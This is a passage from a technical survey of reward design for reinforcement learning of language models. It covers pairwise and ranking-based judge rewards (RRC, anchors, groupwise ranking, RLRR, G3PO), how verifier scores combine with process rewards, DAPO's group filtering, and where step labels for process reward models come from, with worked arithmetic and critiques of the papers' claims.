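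Comparing all pairs beat scoring one at a time on every test, and using a pivot gave only part of that improvement. Sets of three did better on hard prompts but worse on the other two tests. This judge was small and had not been trained for the job, which may be why comparisons helped it so much more than they helped Song and colleagues' trained judge.

None of these schemes has to handle very long reasoning. For the mathematics experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues turned off the policy's extended thinking during training and capped responses at 4,096 tokens so that the judge could read complete answers.

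### Why token probabilities make poor rewards

Pairwise judges return preferences, but GRPO needs a number for each trace. A common solution is to use the probability that the judge assigns to its own verdict. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes much of a judge's ability. They trained a scalar model and a judge on the same human preferences. The judge ranked responses considerably better than the scalar model but was hardly better as a source of rewards. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the judge's probabilities scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained on the scalar model.

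The judge compares a trace with a reference response that the policy generated by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge writes out its reasoning and then names the better response, "A" or "B". The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the trace's letter.

The letter's probability usually doesn't capture the judge's uncertainty, because the text before it has already determined the verdict. Once the judge has written that response B makes an algebra error, "A" is nearly certain to follow. The uncertainty is in which critique the judge writes. If 60% of its possible critiques would favor A, a reward of 0.6 would reflect that, but any single critique leads to a probability close to 1 or 0. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a judge trained to label single responses. Of its probabilities, 42.3% were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and only 11.7% were in between.

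Rewards like these mostly separate the traces in a group that beat the reference from those that lost to it. If all eight traces beat it, their rewards may all fall between 0.98 and 0.99, and GRPO enlarges those small differences as if they were meaningful.

Leaving out the written reasoning makes the probabilities less extreme, but the judge then has to decide without working through the responses. With 8-billion-parameter judges, this lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score slightly, from 35.8% to 35.1%. With the smaller judge, averaging the probabilities over several critiques gave a policy that scored only 30.1%, compared with 32.8% for a majority vote over the critiques, although averaging should recover the loss. So extreme probabilities are probably not the whole problem. Comparing every trace with the same reference also limits what the rewards can express.

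### Counting wins

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) discards the probabilities and keeps only the verdicts. Its design starts from two requirements. The better of two traces must get the higher reward (*order preservation*), and the gap between their rewards must be proportional to the gap in quality (*margin awareness*).

The second requirement matters because GRPO's advantages depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. The advantages equal those computed from true quality if and only if these gaps are proportional to the gaps in quality.

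In the first version of RRC, the judge compares every pair of traces in the group, and each trace earns

r = α × (number of wins)

With α = 0.1 and eight traces, the rewards range from 0 to 0.7. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which should make α irrelevant, but results got worse when α rose above 1. The team attributes this to amplified noise. A simpler explanation is that they also gave each response one point for using the required format, and a larger α reduces that point's relative weight.

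A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair, so RRC can query it several times per pair and take the majority. If each call is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of eight calls, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right about 87% of the time. But voting can't correct a consistent mistake. If the judge gets a particular pair wrong 60% of the time, the same vote gets it wrong 71% of the time.

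### Repairing cycles

Verdicts that look reliable can still form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of rewards can preserve all three results. Ou and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second and third, the second beats the third and fourth, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first. Their win counts are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The first and second tie although the first won their comparison, and the fourth scores less than the first despite beating it. Win counting preserves the order of every pair only when there are no cycles, although Wang and colleagues write that it guarantees order preservation.

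Their repair is to try to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which is known as the Kemeny rule. Checking every ranking of eight traces would be slow, so they use a shortcut. It accepts results from most to least lopsided, adds whatever each one implies together with those already accepted, and skips any that would complete a cycle.

Suppose A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The procedure accepts A over B, then B over C. Together these imply A over C, so the procedure discards C's 5–3 win over A. The final order of A, B, C contradicts six votes, while the next best order contradicts ten. With only one vote per pair, every margin is the same, and the procedure has no basis for choosing which result to discard.

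Removing the repair lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with the larger one.

### Whether win counts reflect quality gaps

Wang and colleagues argue that win counting also meets the second requirement, because a much better trace will beat more rivals than a slightly better one. But a narrow win and a large win both count as one, so this works only if some rivals fall between the two traces in quality.

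Take four traces whose true qualities are 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0, and a judge that is always right:

| True quality | Wins | Advantage from wins | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 3 | +1.34 | +0.61 |
| 8.9 | 2 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 8.8 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

The third trace is almost as good as the first, but win counting makes the policy less likely to write it.

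The same thing happens in every group with consistent verdicts. Eight traces then have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and their advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps, whether the traces are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless. This resembles the reward collapse that Song, Cai and colleagues found in models trained on complete rankings. RRC's published algorithm imposes equal steps even when the verdicts are inconsistent, because it sorts the traces into a strict order and then rewards each one for the number of traces below it.

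An inconsistent judge can provide some information about how close two traces are in quality, because similar traces will split its votes. A majority vote discards this information by treating 5–3 like 8–0. Ou and colleagues keep it by counting every vote separately. But the share of votes measures the judge's confidence, not how much better one trace is. A trace with a trivial but obvious flaw, such as a typo in the last line, could lose every vote.

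### Anchor responses

RRC's second version replaces the rivals with *anchors*, responses that a reference policy generates before training begins. Each trace receives a reward of α for every anchor it beats, so its total reward shows roughly where it would rank among the reference policy's outputs.

Comparing traces with anchors better reflects how far apart the traces are in quality. If the four traces above are compared with eight anchors with qualities of 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 8.5, the first three beat all eight and the last beats one. Their advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, close to those computed from true quality.

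However, the three good traces now tie. As the policy improves, more of its traces will beat every anchor, and when all the traces in a group do, the reward provides no signal. Wang and colleagues prefer fixed anchors because anchors from the current policy would improve with it, so the same response would earn less and less. GRPO already cancels any decline that the whole group shares, so this is less of a concern than they suggest. Replacing the anchors occasionally would keep them within the range of the policy's traces.

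The anchors also need variety. In the experiments, 8 or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain. Using 256 brought no further improvement and sometimes gave slightly worse results, possibly because many were redundant.

### What RRC achieved

The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts, with eight responses per prompt. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models, for a policy that reasons before it answers:

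| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probabilities | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Win counts | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Win counts, eight votes, repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
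| Eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The first three tests use chat prompts, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 is a selection of competition problems. The paper's main result is a rise on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%. The comparison is between a method that calls the judge once per trace and one that calls it 64 times per trace, for eight votes on each of eight anchors.

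A fairer comparison gave both methods the same number of calls to the 3-billion-parameter judge. Most of the advantage remained on the chat prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where win counts reached 36.4% and anchors 35.8%, against 32.8% for probabilities with majority voting. On MATH-500, win counts scored 45.6% and anchors 46.4%, against 45.2%, so little of the advantage remained. When the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, win counts without voting scored slightly lower on MATH-500 than probabilities did (48.0% against 48.8%), though anchors reached 51.8%.

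The judges read only the final responses, not the reasoning that led to them. RRC's results therefore support ranking as a way to use a judge, but they don't show how well a judge can rank reasoning.

### Counting the calls

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of judge calls. For m traces and n anchors, comparing all pairs takes m(m − 1)/2 calls and using anchors takes m × n. Anchors therefore save calls only when n is less than (m − 1)/2, which for eight traces means at most three anchors. The experiments used eight traces and eight anchors, so they needed 64 calls per group instead of 28. With eight votes per comparison, the totals are 512 and 224. The paper also says that the number of calls for all pairs grows in proportion to m log m, but its own formula grows with the square of m.

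Reported training time was shorter with anchors (10.6 hours) than with all pairs (13.2 hours), compared with 10.5 hours for probabilities and 8.2 hours for the scalar model. The time saved by using anchors instead of all pairs may come from scheduling rather than from fewer comparisons. The team ran its judges in parallel with training, and a comparison with an anchor can start as soon as one trace is finished, whereas a comparison between two traces has to wait for the slower one. The reported 0.5 milliseconds per batch for the ranking computation presumably covers only the arithmetic after the comparisons, since a language model can't write even one critique in that time.

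NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reduces the number of judge calls by comparing responses in a circle. The judge compares the first response with the second, the second with the third, and so on, ending with the last and the first. NVIDIA used groups of 16 responses, so each group needed 16 calls instead of the 120 required to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets the judge's order bias without extra calls.

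NVIDIA's judge compares each response with two neighbours. Counting wins would allow only 0, 1 or 2 per response, so the judge instead gives both responses in a pair a score from 1 to 5, and each response's base reward is the average of its two scores. These scores can show whether a gap is large or small, but the judge's standard shifts between calls, as in pointwise scoring, because each response is compared with different neighbours.

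The rule for ties also distorts the gaps between scores. The judge rates each pair from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two scores are equal, the first response gains 3.5 minus this rating and the second loses the same amount. If both responses score 4 and the rating is 3, they end up with 4.5 and 3.5, as far apart as responses that scored 4 and 3. A rating of 2 would put them three points apart.

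As in RRC, the judge read only the final answers. The unjudged reasoning kept getting longer during training, and NVIDIA had to add a reward for brevity.

For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a later model built on the same base, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to comparing every pair of responses, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses. They did this to get a higher-quality training signal, and combined the scores in the same way as before. They did not test the two schemes against each other, and the rest of the training differed too much for the models' benchmark results to show whether the extra 104 calls per prompt were worthwhile.

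## Turning a ranking into a reward beside an answer check

RRC works on chat responses, which no program can mark right or wrong. In mathematics a verifier can mark the answer, so the reward has to combine the verifier's score of 1 or 0 with a measure of the reasoning. A careless combination can give a higher reward to a well-written wrong answer than to a clumsy correct one. For example, if the verifier's score has a weight of 0.4 and a quality score between 0 and 1 has a weight of 0.6, a correct trace with a quality score of 0.2 gets 0.52, while a wrong one with a quality score of 0.9 gets 0.54.

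### Keeping wrong answers below correct ones

The simplest fix is to give the verifier more than half of the weight. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum then ranks every correct trace above every wrong one, provided the quality score lies between 0 and 1.

A *gate* multiplies the quality score by the verifier's result, so a wrong answer gets no reward for its style. In the second training stage of *SCOPE-RL*, Liu and colleagues give a wrong answer a reward of zero and a correct answer its process score. *StructReward* (2026) gates only the process score and adds a fixed reward for a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a search agent for which a gate worked after a plain sum of rewards had failed.

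A strict gate gives no signal when every answer in the group is wrong. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore lets wrong answers keep a quarter of their process credit. Its weights cap the reward for a wrong answer at 1.45, below the reward for any correct answer in the right format.

All these rules put the rewards in the right order, but GRPO also compares each reward with the group's mean. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct trace can get a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the verifier's. Suppose a strict gate gives four correct traces their process scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 as rewards, and gives four wrong traces zero. The mean is 0.19, so the correct trace with 0.05 gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

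### The Groupwise Ranking Reward

Jia and colleagues combine the verifier with a ranking from a judge. The judge reads all the correct traces in a group at once, together with the reference answer, and sorts them into tiers. Traces of equal quality share a tier. If K traces are correct, each one gets the score

s = (b + c/2) / (K − 1)

where b is the number of correct traces in lower tiers and c is the number of other traces in the same tier. The score is the share of comparisons that the trace wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Its average over the correct traces is always 0.5, because each comparison hands out exactly one point. The reward for a correct trace is

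R = 1 + λ(s − 0.5)

and a wrong trace gets 0. If only one trace is correct, it gets 1. The experiments used λ = 1, so a correct trace earns between 0.5 and 1.5. The judge can't change the group's average reward, only how the correct traces share it.

Take a group of eight with four correct traces, which the judge sorts into A, then B and C together, then D:

| Trace | Score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the verifier alone |
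|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1.00 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Four wrong traces | – | 0 | −0.89 | −1.00 |

D's reward equals the group's mean, so training neither reinforces it nor discourages it.

The mean reward equals the share of correct traces. A correct trace alone in the bottom tier has a reward of 0.5, so its advantage is negative whenever more than half of the group is correct. If all eight traces are correct and the judge ranks them without ties, the rewards run from 1.5 down to 0.5 and the advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. The bottom four traces then get negative advantages although their answers are right.

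A smaller λ helps in groups that contain both correct and incorrect traces. With λ = 0.2, the lowest-ranked correct trace earns 0.9, which is above the group mean even if seven of the eight traces are correct. But if all eight are correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ, and the lowest-ranked trace again gets an advantage of −1.53.

This penalty serves its purpose when the reasoning derives −11 and the answer is 10. But it can also discourage a valid solution, such as a sound proof that happens to be the least elegant of eight. The main protection is that the judge can declare ties. It is instructed not to force an order without a clear difference in quality, and a group in which every trace ties gets no ranking reward.

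### Four rewards compared

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model with 7 billion parameters that takes images and text as input, in four runs with different rewards. The first used the verifier alone. The second added the average step score from a PRM of the same size, which marks each step true or false. The third added a score between 0 and 1 from a judge that was given one trace at a time, and the fourth used the group ranking. The judge in the third and fourth runs was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that takes only text, so it judged the traces without the images. All four runs sampled eight traces per problem and went through the same data twice.

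The team tested the policies on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. Another judge checked whether each trace's reasoning supported its final answer. *Reliability-conditioned accuracy* is ordinary accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly but with inconsistent reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
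|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Verifier alone | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With PRM | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With single scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With group ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of that gain disappears when inconsistent traces are excluded. On this stricter measure, group ranking beat the verifier alone by 7.3 points, with 5.0 from better consistency and 2.3 from more correct answers. It beat single scores by 2.4 points, with 2.1 from more correct answers and only 0.3 from better consistency, so a judge that reads one trace at a time already removed most of the inconsistency.

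The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Only the group judge had the reference answer. As the paper defines them, the PRM and single-score rewards also went to traces with wrong answers, and they had the same weight as the verifier's reward. A wrong trace whose steps all passed the PRM therefore earned 1, the same as a correct trace whose steps all failed. Limiting those two rewards to traces with correct answers might have closed part of the gap.

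Jia and colleagues argue that ranking is also more stable than single scores. They scored eight traces for each of 500 problems four times, and the variance between repeats was 0.026 for single scores and 0.016 for the ranking reward. But the ranking reward is always zero for wrong traces, which lowers its average variance. If half the traces were wrong, the variance among the correct ones would be about 0.032, higher than for single scores.

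### How far the metric depends on a judge

A language model performs the consistency check. The paper does not name this judge or report how often its verdicts agree with people's. The team inspected some of the verdicts by hand and found two recurring mistakes. In some multiple-choice problems, the options appear only in the image, so the judge can't match the letter in the final answer to the value in the reasoning. Other traces give a provisional answer and later revise it with little explanation, and the judge treats the earlier answer as the conclusion.

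These mistakes would hardly affect the comparison if they were equally common in every run, but they may not be, because training changes how a policy writes. A policy trained with a judge may state its conclusions more explicitly, which would make them easier for another judge to find.

The 510 open-ended questions are a useful check because they have no option letters to misread. The verifier-only policy and the ranking policy both answered 44.7% of them correctly. The judge flagged 3.1% of all the verifier-only policy's answers (about 16) as correct but inconsistent, compared with 0.4% (about 2) for the ranking policy. Hidden options therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though misreadings of late revisions could still explain some of it.

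Even if every flag were a false alarm, the ranking policy would still lead the verifier-only policy by 2.3 points, the difference in their ordinary accuracy. The size of the remaining gain depends on the judge and on which runs are compared. Under the verifier alone, reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140, so stopping at the peak would have removed about half of the 7.3-point gap. Another verifier-only run on the same data, which the paper uses to compare datasets, ended at 49.9%. That is 2.5 points above the first run, a difference as large as group ranking's lead over single scores.

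Changing the data also helped. Training with only the verifier on GSM8K, a set of text-only school arithmetic problems, gave 50.7% on the same five benchmarks.

The metric also covers less than the reward does. It counts a trace that reaches 10 through a false step and then answers 10 as reliable, because the trace and the answer are consistent. The judge that ranks traces should penalize that step, but the results don't show whether the policy learned to avoid such steps.

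### A small bonus for rank

Niu and colleagues developed a related method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), which ranks wrong traces as well as correct ones. Its hybrid version adds a small bonus to the verifier's result v:

R = v + τ tanh(r_max/r − 1)

Here r is the trace's rank, with 1 as the best, r_max is the lowest rank, and τ is 0.1. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.1 and can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one. A second version, which they call pure, uses only the rank:

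R = (r_max − r) / (r_max − 1)

As Niu and colleagues say, the tanh rule strongly favors the top-ranked traces over the rest, but it hardly separates the top traces from one another. The table gives the bonus before multiplication by τ, and the advantages that GRPO would compute if all eight answers were correct. It also includes a reciprocal rule from Jia and colleagues' experiments, which scores each trace 1/r and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

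| Rank | tanh | Linear | Reciprocal | Advantage, tanh | Advantage, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | +1.12 | +1.53 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.857 | 0.429 | +1.10 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.714 | 0.238 | +0.93 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.571 | 0.143 | +0.47 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.429 | 0.086 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.322 | 0.286 | 0.048 | −0.71 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.020 | −1.20 | −1.09 |
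| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 | −1.53 |

Under the tanh rule, the reward gap between the first and second traces is 0.005, about 29 times smaller than under the linear rule, and the largest gaps are in the middle of the ranking. The small gap at the top makes sense if the ranking model often confuses the two best traces, but not if the aim is to find the single best one. The reciprocal rule, by contrast, uses more than half of its range to separate first from second.

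Other linear rules differ from the pure version only in scale. *RankBuffer* (2026) spreads its rewards from −1 to 1, which gives the same advantages after GRPO's normalization. *GOPO* (2026), a method for tasks without a verifier, skips the normalization and uses evenly spaced ranks from +2 to −2 directly as advantages.

The choice of rule may not matter much. Jia and colleagues tried four rules in their setup, including the reciprocal rule and one with exponential decay, and reliability-conditioned accuracy ranged only from 53.2% to 54.7%. One likely reason is that these rules differ only when several traces are correct. With two correct traces, almost any rule gives one trace the top score and the other the bottom score.

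The weight given to the ranking matters more. In a group with four correct and four wrong traces, RLRR's hybrid reward gives the best correct trace an advantage of +1.01 and the fourth-best +0.97. The Groupwise Ranking Reward would give them +1.77 and 0 if the judge ranked them without ties. RLRR's advantages in mixed groups therefore depend almost entirely on the verifier, and its ranking has a large effect only when all the answers are correct or all are wrong.

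### Correctness, length, then quality

RLRR's ranks come from a 7-billion-parameter model that reads four traces at a time and predicts their order. Ranking a group of eight takes two calls, and traces in different calls are never compared with each other. Much of the model's training data was ordered by the scores of an ordinary scalar reward model, but where those scores put a wrong answer above a correct one, a stronger language model ranked the traces instead.

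A program then sorts the traces again, placing correct traces before wrong ones. Among correct traces, those in a shorter length bin come first, with bins 2,048 tokens wide. The ranking model's order decides only between correct traces in the same bin and between wrong traces. Training capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so there are only about four bins. Still, a correct trace in a shorter bin outranks any correct trace in a longer bin, even one with much better reasoning that is only a few tokens longer.

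Removing the length rule barely changed average accuracy across six benchmarks (47.2% versus 47.1% with the rule) but lengthened responses from 6,013 tokens to 6,317. Removing the correctness rule lowered average accuracy to 45.7%.

The last part of RLRR limits the penalties on correct traces. After GRPO computes the advantages, the trainer raises any correct trace's advantage to at least −0.001 and lowers any wrong trace's advantage to at most +0.001. If all eight answers are correct, training reinforces the top four and barely discourages the bottom four. If all eight are wrong, it discourages the bottom four and barely reinforces the top four. A direct penalty from the ranking can no longer make a correct answer noticeably less likely, but RLRR also can't effectively discourage correct answers with bad reasoning, which the Groupwise Ranking Reward was designed to do.

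### What RLRR achieved

Niu and colleagues trained two policies that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs to teach them reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle, and average response length in tokens. DAPO is the variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards.

| Method | 1.5B: mathematics | Logic | Tokens | 8B: mathematics | Logic | Tokens |
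|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3% | 7.4% | 10,050 | 61.6% | 32.4% | 7,871 |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 6,943 | 62.9% | 54.3% | 6,567 |
| DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 9,536 | 64.2% | 63.3% | 5,871 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4% | 24.8% | 6,484 | 65.9% | 64.8% | 5,025 |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5% | 18.8% | 6,727 | 64.1% | 61.9% | 5,287 |

The hybrid version beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points in mathematics and by more than 10 in logic, with shorter responses. The pure version did about as well as DAPO on the larger model.

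However, judging the reasoning may account for less than half of the gain. In a further test with the smaller model, the team kept correct traces above wrong ones but ordered the traces within each set at random. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model. The random order therefore produced 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain over GRPO.

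The limits on advantages may explain this, if the random-order run kept them. With those limits, a random order gives each trace an average advantage of about +0.45 in a group of eight correct traces and about −0.45 in a group of eight wrong ones. The policy therefore gets a signal about correctness from groups that give no signal under GRPO, even though the ranks carry no information. This explanation is uncertain because replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline should have a similar effect, but that lowered accuracy in another of the team's experiments.

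RLRR's advantage over GRPO also depends on group size. With eight traces per problem, RLRR averaged 55.3% and GRPO 54.3%. With sixteen, both averaged 55.4%. Larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong, so there are fewer groups where RLRR can recover a training signal that GRPO misses, but generating sixteen traces takes twice as much computation as generating eight.

### Using only the order

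G3PO, by Pronesti and colleagues, replaces the verifier's number with a ranking. It sorts the traces by correctness, then by a PRM's score, and gives them evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. Traces that tie on both get the average of their ranks.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from 2024, G3PO averaged 42.1% on seven benchmarks. GRPO averaged 37.4% with the verifier alone. When its reward was a weighted sum of the verifier and the same PRM score, it averaged 36.0%, 37.5% and 39.5% with 20%, 50% and 80% of the weight on the verifier. The 80% sum also keeps every correct trace above every wrong one, so the strict priority of correctness, which the team credits for G3PO's result, can't explain its 2.6-point lead over that sum. The even spacing may explain it, since it gives the PRM's ranking its full effect in every group. The mathematics results also come from a single run of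 each method.

Even spacing can give advantages the wrong sign. In a group with one correct trace, that trace gets +2, but the three highest-ranked wrong traces get +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, so training reinforces wrong answers. With seven correct traces, three of them get negative advantages. This happens even though the order is right in both cases. RLRR's limits would prevent it, but G3PO has no equivalent. G3PO's good results suggest that these errors did little harm overall on these tasks, perhaps because the wrong traces that the PRM ranked highest contained many sound steps.

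All methods that put correctness first also inherit the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier rejects a correct answer because of its format, G3PO ranks the trace below every accepted one, however high its PRM score. With a weighted sum, a high PRM score could offset part of the error.

### Discarding uniform groups instead

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, handles uniform groups without a learned scorer. The trainer samples sixteen responses per problem and replaces uniform groups until it has a full batch of 512 problems, because a batch with many uniform groups gives a smaller and noisier update.

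In the original experiment, adding this filter as the last of several changes to GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The policy, Qwen2.5-32B, was larger than the models in the ranking experiments. Other results are less favorable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with groups of eight, the filter increased computation without improving accuracy. Niu and colleagues tested training data at three levels of difficulty, and DAPO scored slightly below plain GRPO at each.

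Discarding groups without mixed outcomes requires extra generation. Niu and colleagues found mixed outcomes in 48% of groups under a verifier, so a trainer would have to generate about 2.1 groups, or 17 traces, for every group of eight it kept. Bay and Yearick show that the discarded share rises as the policy improves. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the policy needed fewer steps and the longest responses determine how long generation takes. The second reason applies only when the hardware can generate the extra responses in parallel.

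Ranking avoids the extra generation but requires running another model. For 100 training steps, Niu and colleagues estimate 72.8 GPU-hours with the verifier alone, 79.1 with their ranking model and 85.5 with a scalar reward model. They give no figure for DAPO. The ranking model adds only 9% to the verifier-only total, but it has just 7 billion parameters and writes no critique. A judge that reasons at length before ranking would add more GPU time.

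Discarding groups also narrows the policy's training data. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that small models lose the most data this way, since most of their uniform groups are entirely wrong. It instead compares a group's average reward with the batch average, which gives every trace in an all-correct group a positive advantage and every trace in an all-wrong group a negative one, without any ranking. This uses groups that would otherwise be discarded but can't distinguish good reasoning from bad within them.

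Training can also avoid generating uniform groups. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts how often the policy will solve each problem and skips those likely to give a uniform result. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) shows in experiments that the learning rate and the split between more problems and more traces per problem can each change which of such methods appears better. Earlier comparisons usually fixed both.

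In a uniform group, the update from a ranking depends entirely on the judge or reward model. DAPO filters these groups out, which avoids training on the judge's mistakes there but also means it can't correct flawed reasoning when all eight traces reach the right answer. A trainer who only partly trusts the judge could discard the uniform groups and rank the correct traces in the mixed ones, where the contrast with wrong answers still contributes to the update.

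## Scoring the parts of a trace and combining them

The rewards described so far give each trace a single score or rank. A PRM scores every step, so it can show where the reasoning went wrong, but ranking whole traces then requires combining the step scores into one number. When Jia and colleagues used the obvious method, averaging, and added the result to the verifier's reward, accuracy after training was about the same as before. Whether another rule works better depends on what the step scores mean, which depends on the labels the PRM learned from.

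### Where step labels come from

The most direct source of step labels is people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) collected 800,000 of them on 75,000 mathematics solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, and OpenAI released the dataset as PRM800K. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The labels stop at the first wrong step, so a PRM gets no examples from them of how to score steps that follow a mistake.

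Human labels are expensive, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. The team used the finished PRM to pick among complete solutions, not to train a policy. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 recent exam questions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whole solutions.

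Math-Shepherd (2024) replaces the labellers with sampling. It labels a step by whether continuations sampled from that point can reach the correct answer, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). With a threshold of one success in eight continuations, a step from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time still passes 57% of the time. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a model that writes software tests. It compares a step's success rate with the rate before that step, and requires at least 50% where there is no earlier success to compare with.

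A judge can also label steps if it has clear instructions. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to judge the steps of a model that answers questions by searching documents. When the researchers labelled 50 traces themselves, they agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. They also compared the judge's labels with those of a stronger language model. Agreement was almost perfect on answer steps (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), moderate on searches (0.52) and close to chance on reasoning steps (0.12). The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that sample, but the low agreement is still concerning because a ranking of reasoning depends on those steps.

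*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses no step labels or known answers. To score a guess about where the first mistake is, it puts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the supposed mistake, then measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. Suppose a trace has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. A minus sign after step 2 then has probability 0.7, so the guess that the first mistake is in step 2 scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while the guess that there is no mistake scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

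The language model scores several traces in one input, so that the marks on earlier traces serve as examples for later ones. A PRM then learns to predict the error positions that score best. The joint score can be high whenever all the traces have the same error position, even if that position is wrong, so the team had to correct for this.

With a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, this PRM located the first mistake in a trace considerably better than the same language model did when it scored traces one at a time. It also chose the best of eight solutions about as well as supervised PRMs, averaging 60.1% on three benchmarks. The same model trained on PRM800K's labels averaged 60.0%, and eight public PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. These scores are so close that the test may not be sensitive enough to show what labels add.

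### A valid step and a promising step

A person or a judge usually labels a step by whether it is *valid*, meaning that it is true and follows from what came before. Sampled continuations instead measure whether the step is *promising*, meaning that the policy is likely to reach the right answer from there. *VersaPRM* (2025) makes the difference explicit by instructing its judge to accept a valid step even if it eventually leads in the wrong direction.

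Suppose one policy writes "17 × 24 = 398" but usually rechecks its products and finds the right value, 408. Another policy multiplies the three logarithm equations in the earlier example, which is a sound idea, but usually makes a mistake when it cancels the unknowns. Eight continuations from each step might give these results:

| Step | Valid | Continuations that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 398" | No | 7 of 8 |
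| Multiplying the three equations | Yes | 1 of 8 |

A PRM trained on continuations would learn to reward the false statement and penalize the sound idea. If the second policy later learned to cancel correctly, the sound idea would become promising, although its validity had not changed. Labels based on continuations therefore go out of date as the policy improves.

The two kinds of label usually agree. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation*, researchers inspected 450 step labels and corrected 46 (about 10%). They checked existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, which probably made them more inclined to agree.

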